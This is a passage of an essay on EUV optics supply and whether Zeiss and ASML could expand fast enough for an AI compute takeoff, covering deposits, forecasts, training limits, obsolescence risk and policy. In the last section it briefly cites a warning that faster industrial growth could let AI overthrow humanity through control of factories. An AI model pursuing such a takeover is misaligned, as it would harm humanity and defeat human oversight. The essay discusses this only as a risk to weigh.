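| Faster new models | About 12 percent per machine in 2027 | No extra sets | Perhaps stronger ones |
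| Upgrades of installed machines | Depends on the upgrade | Perhaps some replacement parts | Perhaps |
| 1,000-watt light source | Up to 50 percent per machine by 2031 | Perhaps more replacement collectors | Probably stronger ones |
| Fewer chips for other products | Up to four times as many for AI | None | None |

Faster assembly uses up the suppliers' spare capacity sooner. Brighter light reduces the need for optics but may increase demand for Trumpf's lasers, which supply the energy for it. If ASML relied on retrofits to get through a mirror shortage, it would have to make sure Trumpf expanded first.

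### Who could promise enough, and would Zeiss believe it?

AI companies could cover the suppliers' risk with a small part of their spending. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion, while the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips cost $1.2 billion. He estimates that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft plan to invest $600 billion in 2026. The cost of doubling Zeiss's EUV capacity isn't public. If it were €10 billion, about five times what Zeiss SMT has borrowed from ASML for plant, the 46 percent deposit from the earlier plant example would be €4.6 billion, less than 1 percent of that $600 billion.

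But these four companies don't buy machines from ASML. Their money would have to pass through chip designers and chipmakers before it reached ASML and then Zeiss, and each company would prefer a rival to pay. The four do sometimes pay years ahead for things they need. Google, for instance, has put down deposits for turbines for 2028 and 2029, according to Patel. Chipmakers may be harder to persuade. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that TSMC is already resisting ASML's planned price increases.

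As in the solar slump, cash up front would be safer for suppliers than a promise to pay later. Investors already worry about defaults. KSL reported that the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology companies reached a record in October 2026.

Patel thinks suppliers hold back mainly because they don't believe in the coming demand. In his account, the AI companies know how many chips they need, Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and firms further up the chain plan for fewer still, sometimes only half. If four firms in a row each cut the forecast by 10 percent, the last one builds for 66 percent of the original. Patel's impression is that Zeiss sees growth from 60 to 100 machines a year as a lot, while he thinks the industry needs a couple of hundred. Zeiss might describe its reasons differently.

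Past forecasts give suppliers good reason to doubt new ones. In 2022, ASML aimed for a capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025. Patel's own firm, SemiAnalysis, doubted at the time that ASML would ship that many or that there would be enough demand (*ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*). ASML expects to make 65 in 2026. A supplier that had built enough capacity for 90 would still have more than a quarter of it idle that year.

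A takeoff would eventually produce more convincing evidence, such as soaring AI revenue, but a supplier that waited for it would be late. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will expand perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns before each new step. It estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, because larger projects need new power plants and eventually new chip factories. A trillion-dollar computing cluster would then arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Zeiss has to build before a chip factory can install its machines, so it would have to commit to each step before investors had seen the returns on the last one.

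ASML could instead pay for an empty hall now and sign a standby contract for equipping it. Zeiss could accept this without believing in a takeoff, as long as it believed ASML would pay.

### Can money or AI shorten the work?

With more money, Zeiss could buy more workstations, but its experienced opticians would still have to train new ones. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss work on EUV optics. If each experienced person can train one newcomer in two years, the workforce could at most double every two years, reaching four times its current size after four years, however much Zeiss spent. That would keep up with demand that doubles every two years, but if demand doubled every year, the workforce would be only a quarter of the size needed after four years.

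Training people before there is work for them would be fairly cheap. If each trainee cost €100,000 a year, 500 would cost €50 million, about 1 percent of what ASML spends at Zeiss SMT and its sister companies. A buyer worried about a takeoff might get more for its money by paying for training than by subsidising machinery, since the trainees would also be useful in an ordinary boom.

AI and faster computers already speed up some work in the industry. In *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026), Nvidia and the Belgian research centre imec describe making the calculations behind chip masks more than 50 times faster. ASML owns about 11 percent of the French AI company Mistral and wants to use its AI to develop products faster, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q3 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). This may help ASML design better machines, but it doesn't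 shorten the months Zeiss spends machining a set of mirrors.

Two estimates of what more capable AI could do for physical production differ widely. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that AI could raise physical output about tenfold just by directing human workers. This combines a factor of 2 from more productive workers, 3 from better-run firms and 2 from office workers who move to manual jobs. After that, robots that build robots might at first double in number in about a year. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note.

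The first two factors come from comparing average workers and firms with the best. Zeiss is the only firm that can make these mirrors, so it probably has much less to gain from good management advice than an average factory does. The third factor would help only if AI could train former office workers in optics manufacturing much faster than Zeiss trains people now.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory, is far less optimistic. The engineer estimates that if an AI did all office work at ten times human speed, growth in advanced chipmaking capacity would rise only from 14 percent a year to 17 or 18 percent over the next two or three years. Concrete would still need time to cure, some equipment faults would still appear only after weeks of running, and a wafer would still spend months in the factory.

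The engineer admits that the figure is a guess, and it may be too low. On ASML's current plans, the number of EUV machines in use will grow by 25 percent in 2027 and by more in 2028 without any such AI. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 to more than 200 machines a year within two years. ASML now hopes to reach about 122 in that time.

Both estimates leave out how Zeiss divides its four years between office work and physical work. Suppose design, permits and negotiations take 40 percent of the time and AI makes them ten times faster. The total would fall to

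4 × (0.6 + 0.4 / 10) = 2.6 years

With demand doubling every year, Zeiss would then need about 6 times its original capacity on opening day instead of 16. Even if AI did the office work instantly, the physical work would still take 2.4 years. To shorten that, AI would have to speed up construction and machining too, for instance by finding a way to measure mirrors with fewer rounds of polishing.

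Builders can sometimes work much faster than usual. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. A hall for EUV mirrors has to meet far stricter conditions, but some of Zeiss's four years may reflect a lack of urgency.

### Plant that a takeoff could make obsolete

A takeoff could also hurt a supplier that had built in time. If AI speeds up research, someone might find a way to print chips without Zeiss's mirrors or Trumpf's lasers. The Samsung engineer counts such a discovery among the few things that could remove the EUV limit. The start-up xLight is already working on a replacement for the laser, and Substrate wants to print with X-rays (its chief executive discussed his plans in an October 2025 interview with Stratechery). Patel expects China to have its own working EUV machines by 2030, but not to be making them in large numbers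 yet.

Suppose a plant costs 100 and the discount rate is 10 percent. To break even, it has to earn 10 a year if it lasts forever, 16 if it becomes obsolete after ten years, 32 if it becomes obsolete after four, and 58 if a rival technology replaces it after two. A supplier that takes talk of a takeoff seriously might therefore demand a much higher price, or refuse to build at all.

This risk calls for a different contract from the risk of a slump. Insurance that pays when worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment fall would pay nothing if sales boomed because customers were buying a new kind of machine. A commitment by ASML to buy a minimum amount of optics would protect Zeiss only if ASML could still pay, and the new technology might ruin ASML too. A deposit from AI companies would be safer, and they could easily afford to lose it if chips had become abundant.

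Chipmakers could also make less advanced chips without EUV, as Chinese firms do, by printing each layer several times. Patel thinks this could happen if computing power became valuable enough, but he considers it unlikely on a large scale because the newest chips gain so much from better design and faster connections as well as finer patterns. On one type of AI work, he says, Nvidia's Blackwell chips outperform the previous generation about twentyfold, though both use the same manufacturing process. Designers could apply some of these improvements to chips made without EUV, which would limit how much chipmakers would pay for more EUV optics.

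### Is faster expansion desirable?

People who want more computing power point to its potential benefits. Davidson and Hadshar expect cheap, abundant physical labour to make it possible to relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the comfort only the very wealthy have now. If they are right, a year's delay would do great harm. Patel expects the United States and its allies to stay ahead if AI advances quickly, but thinks China could overtake them in chipmaking if progress takes longer.

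Others value the time that a hardware limit leaves. Davidson and Hadshar themselves warn that faster industrial growth could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many ways of doing so involve control of new factories and equipment. Faster growth could also give one country a decisive military advantage. The Samsung engineer argues that slow chip production leaves time for safety research and for political institutions to adapt, and that equipment orders and construction sites give years of warning. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an older essay, argues that governments could deliberately delay the emulation of human brains on computers by regulating chip factories, because these are expensive and vulnerable to state action. Regulators would have even fewer plants to watch if they focused on EUV optics.

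However, a shortage of optics would slow the most advanced AI only late and unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers chip production unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues, partly because the biggest AI companies can take a larger share of the chips. Phone makers, universities and small AI firms would run short first. AI companies could also keep improving their algorithms on the chips they have, as the Samsung engineer points out. A shortage also wouldn't make them use the extra time, or their scarce chips, for safety.

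It is also easier to leave capacity unused than to create it in a hurry. Governments that want to slow AI down can restrict the sale or use of EUV machines even after Zeiss has expanded, but if they want more chips and Zeiss hasn't expanded, they will have to wait years. This favours building early, provided that governments would impose such restrictions. Anyone who doubts they would has reason to prefer that Zeiss not build the plant, because its owners and customers would press for permission to use it. At Zeiss's past pace, a complex started at the end of 2026 would open around the start of 2031, so the decision would matter little to either side if the takeoff came before then.
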